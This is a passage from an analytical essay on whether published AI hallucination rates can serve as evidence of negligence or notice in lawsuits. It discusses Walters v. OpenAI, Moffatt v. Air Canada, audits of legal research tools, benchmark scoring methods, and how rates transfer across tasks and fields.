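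In terms of the Hand formula, Walters proved only that errors had some probability. A published rate would have made that probability more precise, but he still needed evidence about precautions, for instance that a rival had halved its error rate with an affordable change that OpenAI had declined to make. Rates could help prove that if someone had measured both systems in the same way.

OpenAI itself used test results to argue that it was careful. Its expert, Jules White, reported that the company's models "continually top various benchmarks" and that the company had "gone to great lengths" to reduce hallucination. He also considered it nearly impossible to predict and prevent every such error. Walters did not try to rebut him. A measured rate of false statements about people, like PersonQA's, would have been far more relevant here than in *Noland*. But OpenAI published its PersonQA results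 for o1, o3 and o4-mini long after Riehl's conversation, and Walters would have needed a test of the much older model Riehl used, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Goldman sees a problem with judging OpenAI by the standards of its industry, because the company is large enough to set them. It will probably always meet its own standard, while smaller developers may not. The objection has some force, but comparative hallucination rates would partly answer it by letting courts measure results as well as effort. A company could spend heavily on reducing errors and still sell a model that makes more of them than its competitors' models.

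Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) describes the test as whether OpenAI knew the statements were false or "was aware of the likelihood" that it was circulating false information. A plaintiff might argue that a high published hallucination rate proves this awareness. Judge Cason looked instead at OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users, and found no malice. Walters had not told OpenAI about the false summary before he sued. A plaintiff who reported a specific falsehood and then saw the model repeat it would have better evidence of knowledge than any general rate.

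General knowledge of hallucinations hurt Walters's case. Riehl had seen ChatGPT give "flat-out fictional" responses before. A notice under the text box warned that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and the terms of use contained a similar disclosure. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without trying to verify it. Wider knowledge of the errors makes it easier for a defendant to argue that nobody should have believed the output.

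That argument fits defamation better than it fits the landlord's claim. Defamation depends on what the reader understood, and Riehl did not believe what he read. The landlord's lawyer believed the tool, and the landlord did not see its answer or the warning. The decision also has limited authority because it comes from a state trial court and Walters conceded he had suffered no actual damages. Goldman thought the claim was too weak for the case to offer much guidance on stronger ones.

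### An airline that lost without any evidence of a rate

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the plaintiff won before the Civil Resolution Tribunal without offering any of the evidence about precautions that Walters lacked. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that a passenger could apply within 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page linked from the reply, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and the airline refused a partial refund.

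The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their relationship as service provider and consumer. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for all the information on its website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

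On breach, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Nobody produced an error rate, a description of the airline's testing or even an explanation of how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have used a language model, since Moffatt's conversation came almost three weeks before ChatGPT's release. The evidence of carelessness was the wrong answer, the correct page that contradicted it, and the airline's failure to explain why customers should trust the page over the chatbot.

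A measured hallucination rate would have been more useful to Air Canada than to Moffatt. If the airline had tested the chatbot on a large set of questions about its fares and corrected the errors, it could have offered the results as evidence of reasonable care. It might still have lost, because checking the chatbot's statements about one refund policy would have taken very little effort.

That low cost also helps explain why Air Canada lost and OpenAI won. Air Canada knew its own policy, whereas OpenAI's expert testified that a developer could not feasibly check every answer for accuracy as the model produced it. Riehl also had several reasons to doubt what the chatbot told him, unlike Moffatt, who had no particular reason to.

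The vendor in the landlord's case falls between OpenAI and Air Canada. It has the judgment in its own database, so it can compare an answer with its source much more easily than OpenAI could check a claim about Walters. But its customer was a lawyer with a professional duty to read the case, and the landlord had no direct relationship with the vendor of the kind that created Air Canada's duty.

### Suits over advice

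Newer lawsuits against OpenAI rely more on product liability and involve people who say they acted on a chatbot's advice. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes *Winters v. OpenAI*, a California suit alleging that health guidance from ChatGPT-4o contributed to a near-fatal medical emergency. The suit's claims include product liability and negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can itself count as negligence. In one message quoted in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT assured the plaintiff that "your current careful recliner-based micro-recovery is exactly what's buying your future".

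A general hallucination rate would be weak evidence about advice like that. The complaint refers to several hundred messages, and in a long conversation a model may build on its own earlier mistakes. A test that grades single answers would not measure this. If the court applies the Restatement's approach to design defects, the plaintiff would do better with evidence that another version of the model, or the same version with different safeguards, gave safer advice in similar conversations.

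A business owner has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco over allegedly faulty legal guidance. In Schrager's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, a commentator named Feldman expects the court to weigh the alleged defect against how a fix would affect the product. She also expects the parties to dispute whether the plaintiff used ChatGPT properly and whether its warnings were sufficient. Abstention would matter to that comparison, because OpenAI could eliminate false legal answers by making ChatGPT refuse every legal question, but users would then lose the useful answers too.

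Plaintiffs may obtain better figures than the published ones. The plaintiffs in a group of coordinated California suits against OpenAI will probably demand internal safety evaluations and model cards, in which developers report test results, according to the National Law Review. Those suits concern psychological harm rather than false statements, but similar demands in a case about false output could reveal error rates for the model and task in dispute, and when the company learned of them.

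## What did the audits of legal research tools find?

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three legal research tools of the kind the landlord's lawyer used and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses. Their audit is the closest thing to a published hallucination rate for the lawyer's tool. Later studies have mostly tested other products or tasks, and the two largest vendors did not take part in the main follow-up on legal research.

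### What the vendors had promised

LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and other companies made similar claims. Casetext, a startup that Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, wrote that its CoCounsel tool "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'". Thomson Reuters wrote that Westlaw avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. According to Magesh and colleagues, none of the companies had published clear evidence for these claims.

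The best-known claim came from Mike Dahn, head of product management for Westlaw, who said on a podcast in February 2024 that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes the surrounding remarks. Dahn had been talking about models that make up cases and statutes, and he went on to say that with RAG "we don't see very often a made-up case name". In context, his claim was mostly about invented sources. The audit gives no separate rate for those, although it found that Westlaw had described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

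LexisNexis meant something similarly narrow. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told LawNext that "linked" meant the user could open the source through a hyperlink, and that if a citation had no link, the company had been unable to validate it.

### Two hundred and two questions

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions in four groups:

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
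| General legal research | 80 | A practice question for the bar exam |
| Specific to a jurisdiction or time | 70 | Whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a particular majority opinion |

The researchers registered their questions publicly on March 22, 2024, when they had run only one of them, so that they could not later choose the questions that made the tools look bad. Over the next month they put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and, for comparison, GPT-4. They tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. GPT-4 had no database to search, and the researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have made it more likely to guess.

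Three people graded the responses by hand as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. A fourth then graded 48 of them without seeing the earlier grades and agreed on 85.4%, or 41 of the 48. Because two graders would sometimes agree by luck, the researchers also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

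The graders' 85.4% agreement and kappa of 0.77 imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of the responses. Their agreement was good for legal questions, but they still disagreed about nearly 15% of the sample, which is not much less than the best tool's hallucination rate. Disagreements in opposite directions would partly cancel out, and the results hardly changed when the researchers rechecked every response they had marked as hallucinated.

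### The same tool at 17% and 46%

The results for the three legal tools were as follows. The intervals and the last column are calculated here from the published percentages.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Rough 95% interval | Hallucinated, as a share of direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 12–22% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 27–40% | 44% |
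| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | Just over 17% | 12–23% | About 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions (interval about 36% to 50%), according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, which reproduces the audit's chart.

The intervals account only for chance in the selection of the 202 questions. They show that the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is too large to be due to that chance, but they don't show whether lawyers ask questions like these.

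In this audit, an incomplete response was either a refusal or a correct answer that didn't cite sources for its main points. The last column leaves these out, which changes the ranking. Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI across all the questions, but more than twice the rate among direct answers. Its overall rate was low because most of its responses were incomplete. Magesh and colleagues did the same calculation and found that Lexis+ AI still had a significantly lower rate than the other two legal tools. Direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 answered without retrieving any sources.

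Forensic scientists have a similar dispute about whether inconclusive results belong in an error rate. The rate among direct answers suits the landlord's case better, but for the Hand formula either rate works if it is multiplied by the matching count. A firm that puts 1,000 questions to Ask Practical Law AI should expect about 175 hallucinated answers, which is 17.5% of all 1,000 questions or 46% of the roughly 380 direct answers. An expert who multiplied 1,000 by 46% would overstate the risk more than twofold.

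Length accounts for some of Westlaw's poor result. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. If errors were spread evenly over the words, Lexis+ AI's rate would rise from 21% to about 31% at Westlaw's length, closing roughly half the gap between them. The same calculation gives only 17% for Ask Practical Law AI, so length can't explain its 46% rate.

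### Holdings turned upside down

The landlord lost because the tool reported the opposite of what a court had held. Magesh and colleagues found the same mistake repeatedly. Of the ten Westlaw errors they explain in detail, four reverse the actual holding. In one, Westlaw cited *Robers v. United States* for a rule about loan collateral that the Supreme Court had rejected in that case. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorized camping on state land and cited the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck it down.

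These examples help the landlord more than the overall percentage does because they show the same kind of error, but the audit does not report how often that error occurred. The closest figures are for reasoning errors, which include mistakes other than reversed holdings. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of Lexis+ AI's, or about 20% and 5% of all questions. The researchers have released half of their data, including the tools' responses and the grades, so an expert witness could count the reversed holdings in that half.

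The audit also found a possible design problem. Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system wrote the answer first, added citations afterward and left out any case that Westlaw's own database marked as bad law. If they are right, users saw no warning on the statements that most needed one. A plaintiff could argue that showing the case with its warning flag would have cost the company very little. But the researchers were guessing without access to the system's internals, and the plaintiff would need the company's internal documents to prove it.

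### Testing the wrong product

The first version of the audit, released in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's main AI research tool, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of how-to guides and articles written by the company's lawyers. Critics thought this was unfair. Greg Lambert, who manages research services at the law firm Jackson Walker, gave the Westlaw tool one of the study's published examples, which asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the same-sex marriage case *Obergefell v. Hodges*. The tool correctly replied that she had not dissented.

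Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had used Practical Law for a purpose it was not built for, and then gave them access to the Westlaw tool. The Westlaw tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often. When they gave a direct answer, the two products hallucinated at about the same rate.

The episode matters for notice because Thomson Reuters controlled who could test its product, so for a while nobody outside the company and its customers could have published a rate for it. A vendor in that position can't fairly argue that the lack of a published rate shows the risk was unknowable. Lambert also criticized the vendors, saying in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that they had "over-promised" on RAG and that the tools could still fool good attorneys.

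### What the 17% was for

Magesh and colleagues write that their rate is "not meant to be an unbiased estimate" of how often legal AI tools hallucinate in ordinary use, and only the vendors know what lawyers ordinarily ask. They were testing the vendors' claim that RAG had solved the problem. A few dozen clear failures are enough to refute that claim, whether or not the questions are typical. They deliberately chose hard questions, reasoning that lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled.

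Thomson Reuters also made this the main point of its reply. Dahn wrote that the study included types of question the company "very rarely or never" saw from customers, though he didn't list them. In the company's own testing, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The accuracy rate was "approximately 90% based on how our customers use it".

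The 22 questions with a false premise can't explain the difference. Westlaw hallucinated on about 67 of the 202 questions. Even if it had hallucinated on all 22 of those, its rate on the other 180 would have been 25%. The tools gave accurate answers most often on the false-premise questions, so removing them would probably make Westlaw's results worse. Perhaps customers' ordinary questions are easier than those in the test, or perhaps the company's graders were more lenient. Neither explanation can be checked, because Thomson Reuters did not publish the questions, the answers or its definition of accuracy.

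The landlord might do better to accept the vendor's 90% figure, which the vendor can't dispute. An error rate of one answer in ten is still above the 8.3% at which checking every answer would pay for itself in the earlier example. Dahn (2024) reports in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that customers had asked the Westlaw tool more than 1.5 million questions by August 2024. At a 10% error rate, that would mean around 150,000 inaccurate answers, though many may have been only slightly wrong.

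LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination", but gave no number. It also objected that the researchers had never contacted it and that they had finished testing before it released an improved version in late April. LexisNexis still used the study in its marketing. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) says that its tool gave accurate responses at "more than three times" the rate of Thomson Reuters's. Having advertised the results, LexisNexis would find it very hard to deny that it knew about the 17% hallucination rate, or to persuade a jury that the research was worthless.

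### Are some errors harmless?

Dahn's August article makes a better argument against relying on a single percentage. Dahn sorts errors into three kinds: a wrong reference in a correct answer, a wrong statement in an otherwise correct answer, and an answer that is entirely wrong. Dahn thinks the first two do little harm, because a lawyer who reads the sources or notices the contradiction will catch them. Dahn considers entirely wrong answers more dangerous but says they were "quite rare" in the company's testing.

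The audit's broad definition does group these together. If most of Westlaw's 33% were wrong references in correct answers, the expected loss would be much smaller than a reader would infer from the rate. Dahn doesn't dispute that misused real cases are errors, and would even drop the word "hallucination" because people often take it to mean only fabrication. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) takes a similar view of what to count, and argues that graders should ask whether the cited authority supports the claim in the relevant court on the relevant date.

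The disagreement is about how much harm such errors do, and it depends on whether lawyers check. Dahn reports that attorneys who saw the tool before its release said they would always verify its answers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief citing nonexistent cases from ChatGPT without reading any of them, and Dahn argues that this "can't be the standard" for judging a product like Westlaw. His view about whom to design for is reasonable, but it also shows that a vendor had considered lawyers who don't open the linked sources.

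The article would hurt the landlord's lawyer even more. Dahn wrote that lawyers would still have to check every answer even if the error rate fell to 1%.

### Where 58% comes from

In the audit, commercial legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and GPT-4 did so on 43% of the same questions. People often compare the legal tools' rates with a much higher figure for general chatbots that comes from a different test. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), for example, reports the 17% to 33% range alongside a rate of "at least 58% of the time" for general-purpose models. That comparison makes the benefit of the legal products look larger than it was.

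The 58% figure comes from *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), which tested four models on randomly selected federal court cases. The questions ranged from whether a case existed to what it had held, and none of the models had a legal database. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Meta's Llama 2 88%. The models did better on newer and more prominent cases. According to LLRX, they did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases.

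Because the cases were chosen at random, the study is a fair test of what the models knew about federal case law, but it is less representative of what lawyers would experience, since they probably ask about prominent cases more often. The models also date from 2023 and, unlike the landlord's tool, couldn't look things up. As evidence against the vendor, the study mainly shows that everyone in the business knew models hallucinated without a database, which is why they were adding one.

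Numbers like these also change as people repeat them. Magesh and colleagues give the top of the earlier study's range as 82% instead of 88%. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) lists Casetext among the tools that hallucinated more than 17% of the time, but the audit never tested a Casetext product. A lawyer who used that paper's figure against Casetext's CoCounsel would be relying on a claim the audit doesn't support.

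### The tests that vendors could leave

The next large comparisons came from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Its first legal report, in February 2025, compared four products with human lawyers on seven tasks, such as summarizing documents and answering questions about them. Thomson Reuters entered CoCounsel in four of the tasks, where it scored between 73.2% and 89.6% and beat the lawyers by more than ten points on average. The seven tasks did not include general research into case law and statutes, which Vals AI left for a separate study.

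That study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), appeared in October. Law firms supplied 200 research questions of the sort they handle in practice, along with model answers, and Vals AI discarded one faulty question. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. In this respect the design was stronger than the Stanford audit's, and the questions were probably closer to everyday work. The results were also close together:

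| | Overall score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage (legal tools) | 74–78%, with ChatGPT | 78–81% |
| ChatGPT with web search | Below the legal tools | 80% |
| Lawyers without generative AI | 69% | Below all four AI products |

Subtracting the accuracy scores from 100% does not give a hallucination rate, because the graders could give partial credit and a tool could lose points for failing to answer. An average of 80% might mean that a fifth of the answers were worthless or that nearly every answer was slightly incomplete, and these would have very different consequences for a client. LLRX does roughly this subtraction when it infers that one response in five contains errors.

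A vendor could cite the comparison with lawyers, because if careful people without AI do no better, it is harder to argue that selling the tool was careless. But the lawyers received fewer scores of zero than the AI products did, and Vals AI thinks the lawyers often lost points because their short answers left out something in the reference answer. For the landlord, an answer that omits a detail is much less dangerous than one that is completely wrong.

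The bigger weakness is that Vals AI tested products only with the vendors' approval and let vendors withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from the February report after Vals AI had written it. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters opted into the October study, and that vLex, another large legal publisher, agreed to take part and then withdrew. If companies can leave when they dislike their scores, the published averages will tend to overstate the industry's performance.

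A company that withdrew after seeing its results has a measured rate, or something like one, in its files, though the withdrawal doesn't prove that its product did badly. The landlord could demand that rate before trial, and it would be better evidence of notice than a published score for another company's product.

### What reaches the finished work

All of these studies assess the tool's answers without measuring whether readers notice the mistakes. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues came closer to measuring this in a 2025 randomized trial, which LLRX summarizes. In the trial, 127 law students did legal tasks with vLex's RAG tool Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model without RAG, or with no AI. The students' work contained roughly as many hallucinations with Vincent AI as with no AI. With o1-preview, their legal analysis improved, but they introduced more hallucinations.

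This helps a vendor dispute causation. A RAG tool can produce many false answers without making the finished work less reliable, if users catch enough of them or would have made as many mistakes on their own. But the trial can't show that this is true for practicing lawyers. Students who know that someone will evaluate their work may be more careful than a busy lawyer with a hearing the next morning, and the sanctions cases show that some lawyers don't check at all. Even so, a study like this comes closer to measuring the missing number in the Hand formula than any benchmark that tests only the tool's answers.

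### No new rate for the current products

Both vendors have changed their products since 2024. LexisNexis introduced its Protégé assistant in January 2025. It renamed Lexis+ AI after the assistant in February 2026, according to its *Lexis+ with Protégé*. Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel in August 2025. In April 2026, LLRX warned that the Stanford study should be read with caution because of such changes. No public re-test of the current products seems to have replaced the study, and *Commit or Abstain?* still cited its hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in October 2026.

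The closest recent substitute is a test of RAG systems that researchers built themselves. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) combined two search methods with four language models and tested the eight systems on 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. On data protection law, GPT-5 hallucinated in 20% of its answers with one search method and 36% with the other, so we can infer fairly little about a vendor's hallucination rate from the model it uses.

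Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. For several systems it is higher than the broader rate, which should be impossible, since every contradicted claim also counts toward the broader one. An opposing expert would ask about this discrepancy. The broader rates are safer to cite, but they concern experimental systems, half of which ran on old and fairly small models.

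The public evidence on products that lawyers can buy today consists mostly of individual reports. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender complains that the Westlaw and Lexis tools "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" they give. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which someone admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Together with *Farris*, these reports are good evidence that the landlord's kind of error still happens and that the vendors have had reason to know it, but they don't show whether it happens in one answer out of five or one out of 500.

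## Does a rate hold for a different task or field?

A hallucination rate is measured with one test's questions, settings and users, and it can be several times too high or too low for others. Litigants will still use rates measured on other systems, because most products have no current published rate of their own. The landlord might offer the rate for the language model inside the research tool, or for a tool that summarizes medical consultations. Such a rate can be good evidence that a kind of error happens, but it is usually poor evidence of how often it happens.

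### Two rates of 4.2%

In the fall of 2026, two of the strongest language models each had a published hallucination rate of 4.2%. OpenAI reported that rate for GPT-6 Astra when it released the model that September. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives the same rate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis. The two tests measure different things, so the match is a coincidence.

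AA-Omniscience leaves correct answers out of the denominator:

rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

The result shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have declined. Voss's article overstates the problem by treating the 4.2% as the share of all factual questions on which Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinated. The model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so the 4.2% applies to at most 55% of them, which means the model hallucinated on at most about 2.3% of all the questions.

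GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, does far worse on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% at the model's highest effort setting, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Yet only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra got 60% of them right, for example, it gave wrong answers to 59% of the remaining 40%, or about 24% of the whole test.

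A lawyer could therefore write that OpenAI's best model hallucinates 4.2% of the time, or 59%, and cite a real source for either figure. The figures are for versions released about two and a half months apart, but the difference between the tests probably explains most of the gap.

OpenAI's 4.2% rate was also unstable. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The rate was 4.2% at 2:23 p.m. on September 3, 2% by 5:20 p.m. and 4.2% again the next day. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points". Noise of that size is small relative to a score of 85%, but about as large as a 4.2% rate itself.

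Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, complained that OpenAI's system card did not even give the number of test items. Without it, nobody can calculate the margin of error for the 4.2% rate. The 95% interval would run from about 2.4% to 6% with 500 items, and from about 3.6% to 4.8% with 5,000. The comparison between the two models was more stable than either figure, since GPT-6 Astra's rate was less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's in both versions of the announcement.

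### Why a knowledgeable model guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers an explanation for why models that know a lot still guess. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than declining to answer earns. Developers who train and choose models for high scores on such tests will therefore end up with models that guess.

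The paper proposes telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A guess with a 50% chance of being right then loses one point on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3), so declining, which scores zero, is better. A guess breaks even at a 75% chance of being right.

OpenAI's blog post about the paper gives SimpleQA results for two models, which show how much depends on the scoring. The last two rows are calculated here from those results:

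| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones. The bottom row uses the AA-Omniscience formula.

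The error rate of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, also depends on whether declined questions are counted. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card, the model answered 12.1% of the questions on a multilingual factual test incorrectly and said it was unsure on 55.2%. If it got the rest right, it was wrong on 27% of the questions it answered. On a separate test of questions with false premises, it failed to reject the premise 20% of the time.

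These tests could help a plaintiff prove breach. The large gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test suggests that developers can train a capable model to decline to answer far more often, and a plaintiff could call that a reasonable alternative design. OpenAI would reply that its model also gives more correct answers than nearly all its rivals, and that a customer who turns on web search faces a different risk. Both replies are fair, so an expert could start from the comparison, but it wouldn't prove carelessness by itself.

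The paper's other main argument helps explain why rates differ between subjects. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can learn it only if it appears in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in that data appear only once, the paper predicts that a model that has completed only its initial training will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Models should therefore make more errors on rare facts than on famous ones.

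The models that Dahl and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since they did better on prominent cases. The researchers worried that a model might be more accurate on California law than on Wyoming law but sound equally confident about both. A hallucination rate measured on famous Supreme Court cases would probably be too low for the landlord's dispute, which depended on an appeal court's ruling about late notice.

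### What the model is given

The landlord's tool had the judgment in its database, so a test of memory is the wrong test for it. Dahl and colleagues distinguish errors that conflict with material in the prompt, such as a bad summary of a judgment, from errors about the law itself. They add that reducing one kind can increase the other. If a lawyer asks for a summary of an opponent's brief that misstates a case, a faithful summary will repeat the misstatement. That summary would pass a test of summarization but be scored as a hallucination on a test of legal accuracy.

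Vectara publishes a leaderboard of hallucination rates in summaries of supplied documents. Voss reports its July 2026 rates as 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older and smaller model. A summarizer mainly has to stay close to the text, so a model with less knowledge can still do well. Earlier in 2026, the blog CodingFleet compared Vectara's results with those from AA-Omniscience and found that no model led both.

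Even the company hosting a model may affect its hallucination rate. CodingFleet lists Llama 3.3 70B at 4.1% on Vectara's test through one host and 4.9% through another, and suggests that model compression or hidden instructions could explain such differences. On a test of 1,000 documents, a gap that small could easily be chance. Still, a vendor that rents a model from one host can't safely advertise a rate measured on another.

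Web search has a larger effect, and it can change which model comes out ahead. The blog post *GPT-5.2* (2025) gives average hallucination rates for three OpenAI models and notes that the rate falls with web browsing. The news site Aigazine gives lower rates for the same models, apparently with browsing turned on:

| | Average rate without browsing | Responses with a major error, with browsing | Incorrect claims, with browsing |
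|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Without browsing, GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than GPT-5 Thinking, but with browsing it did worse. A buyer who used the results without browsing to choose between them, and then gave the model web access, would have picked the less reliable one.

The rates for GPT-5 Thinking also conflict with the OpenAI chart that put its errors at 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses, again with browsing. The later rate by claim is about a quarter of the earlier one, while the later rate by response is about 50% higher. OpenAI most likely changed the test questions or the grading, although it may also have updated the model. Either way, neither rate held when the same company tested the same product again.

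### Clinics, recordings and news

Rates from other fields run from about 1% to 45%, and much of that range comes from what the researchers chose to count.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in consultation notes written by a language model. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, or about 190, and judged 44% of those serious enough to affect a patient's care if nobody corrected them. They also reported a 3.45% omission rate. The usual definitions of hallucination ignore omissions, although a missing allergy could hurt a patient as badly as an invented one.

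In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech transcription system, Whisper, in 2023. Not counting ordinary misheard words, about 1% of the transcribed clips contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these invented passages, 38% included harmful content such as references to violence. The errors were more common when speakers paused for longer, as people with the language disorder aphasia often do. A hospital should therefore have expected a higher rate when using Whisper in a stroke clinic than when using it to record staff meetings.

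The highest of these figures comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but that total includes poor sourcing, which affected 31%. The share with major accuracy problems, 20%, is closer to what most people mean by a hallucination rate.

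| Study | Unit | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence in a clinical note | Content the consultation did not support | 1.47% |
| Koenecke and colleagues | Audio clip | A whole invented phrase or sentence | About 1% |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | Answer about the news | Any significant problem | 45% |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | Answer about the news | A major accuracy problem | 20% |

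We can't tell from these studies whether AI is more reliable in medicine than in news. If each news answer had 20 sentences and errors were independent, a major error in 20% of answers would mean an error in about 1.1% of sentences, which is lower than the rate for clinical notes. With 10 sentences per answer, the figure would be 2.2%, which is higher. Even if the graders had defined errors the same way and the questions had been equally hard, the ranking would still depend on the length of the answers.

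A single field doesn't have one rate either. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on several versions of HealthBench, a set of health conversations with a scoring guide. The model scored 95.5 out of 100 on the Consensus version and 36.6 on the Hard version. The gap shows that a figure for "accuracy in health care" means little unless the questions are specified, though these scores are not hallucination rates.

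### The arithmetic of transfer

If someone has measured a separate rate for each type of question, a different mix of questions is easy to adjust for:

overall rate = sum of (share of use × rate) over all types of question

Suppose a legal research tool hallucinates on 10% of routine questions and 40% of hard ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%

If 90% of the questions in practice are routine, users will see:

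0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%

Although the tool is the same in both calculations, an expert who applied the test result to a law firm that asks 1,000 questions a year would predict 250 false answers instead of 130.

A court may not need to decide which mix is right. In the earlier example, checking every answer paid for itself at any hallucination rate above about 8.3%, and both 13% and 25% are well above that. The overall rate for any mix must fall between the lowest and highest rates for the separate types, here 10% and 40%. A plaintiff who can prove the rate for each type can therefore establish a minimum overall rate of 10% without the vendor's usage logs.

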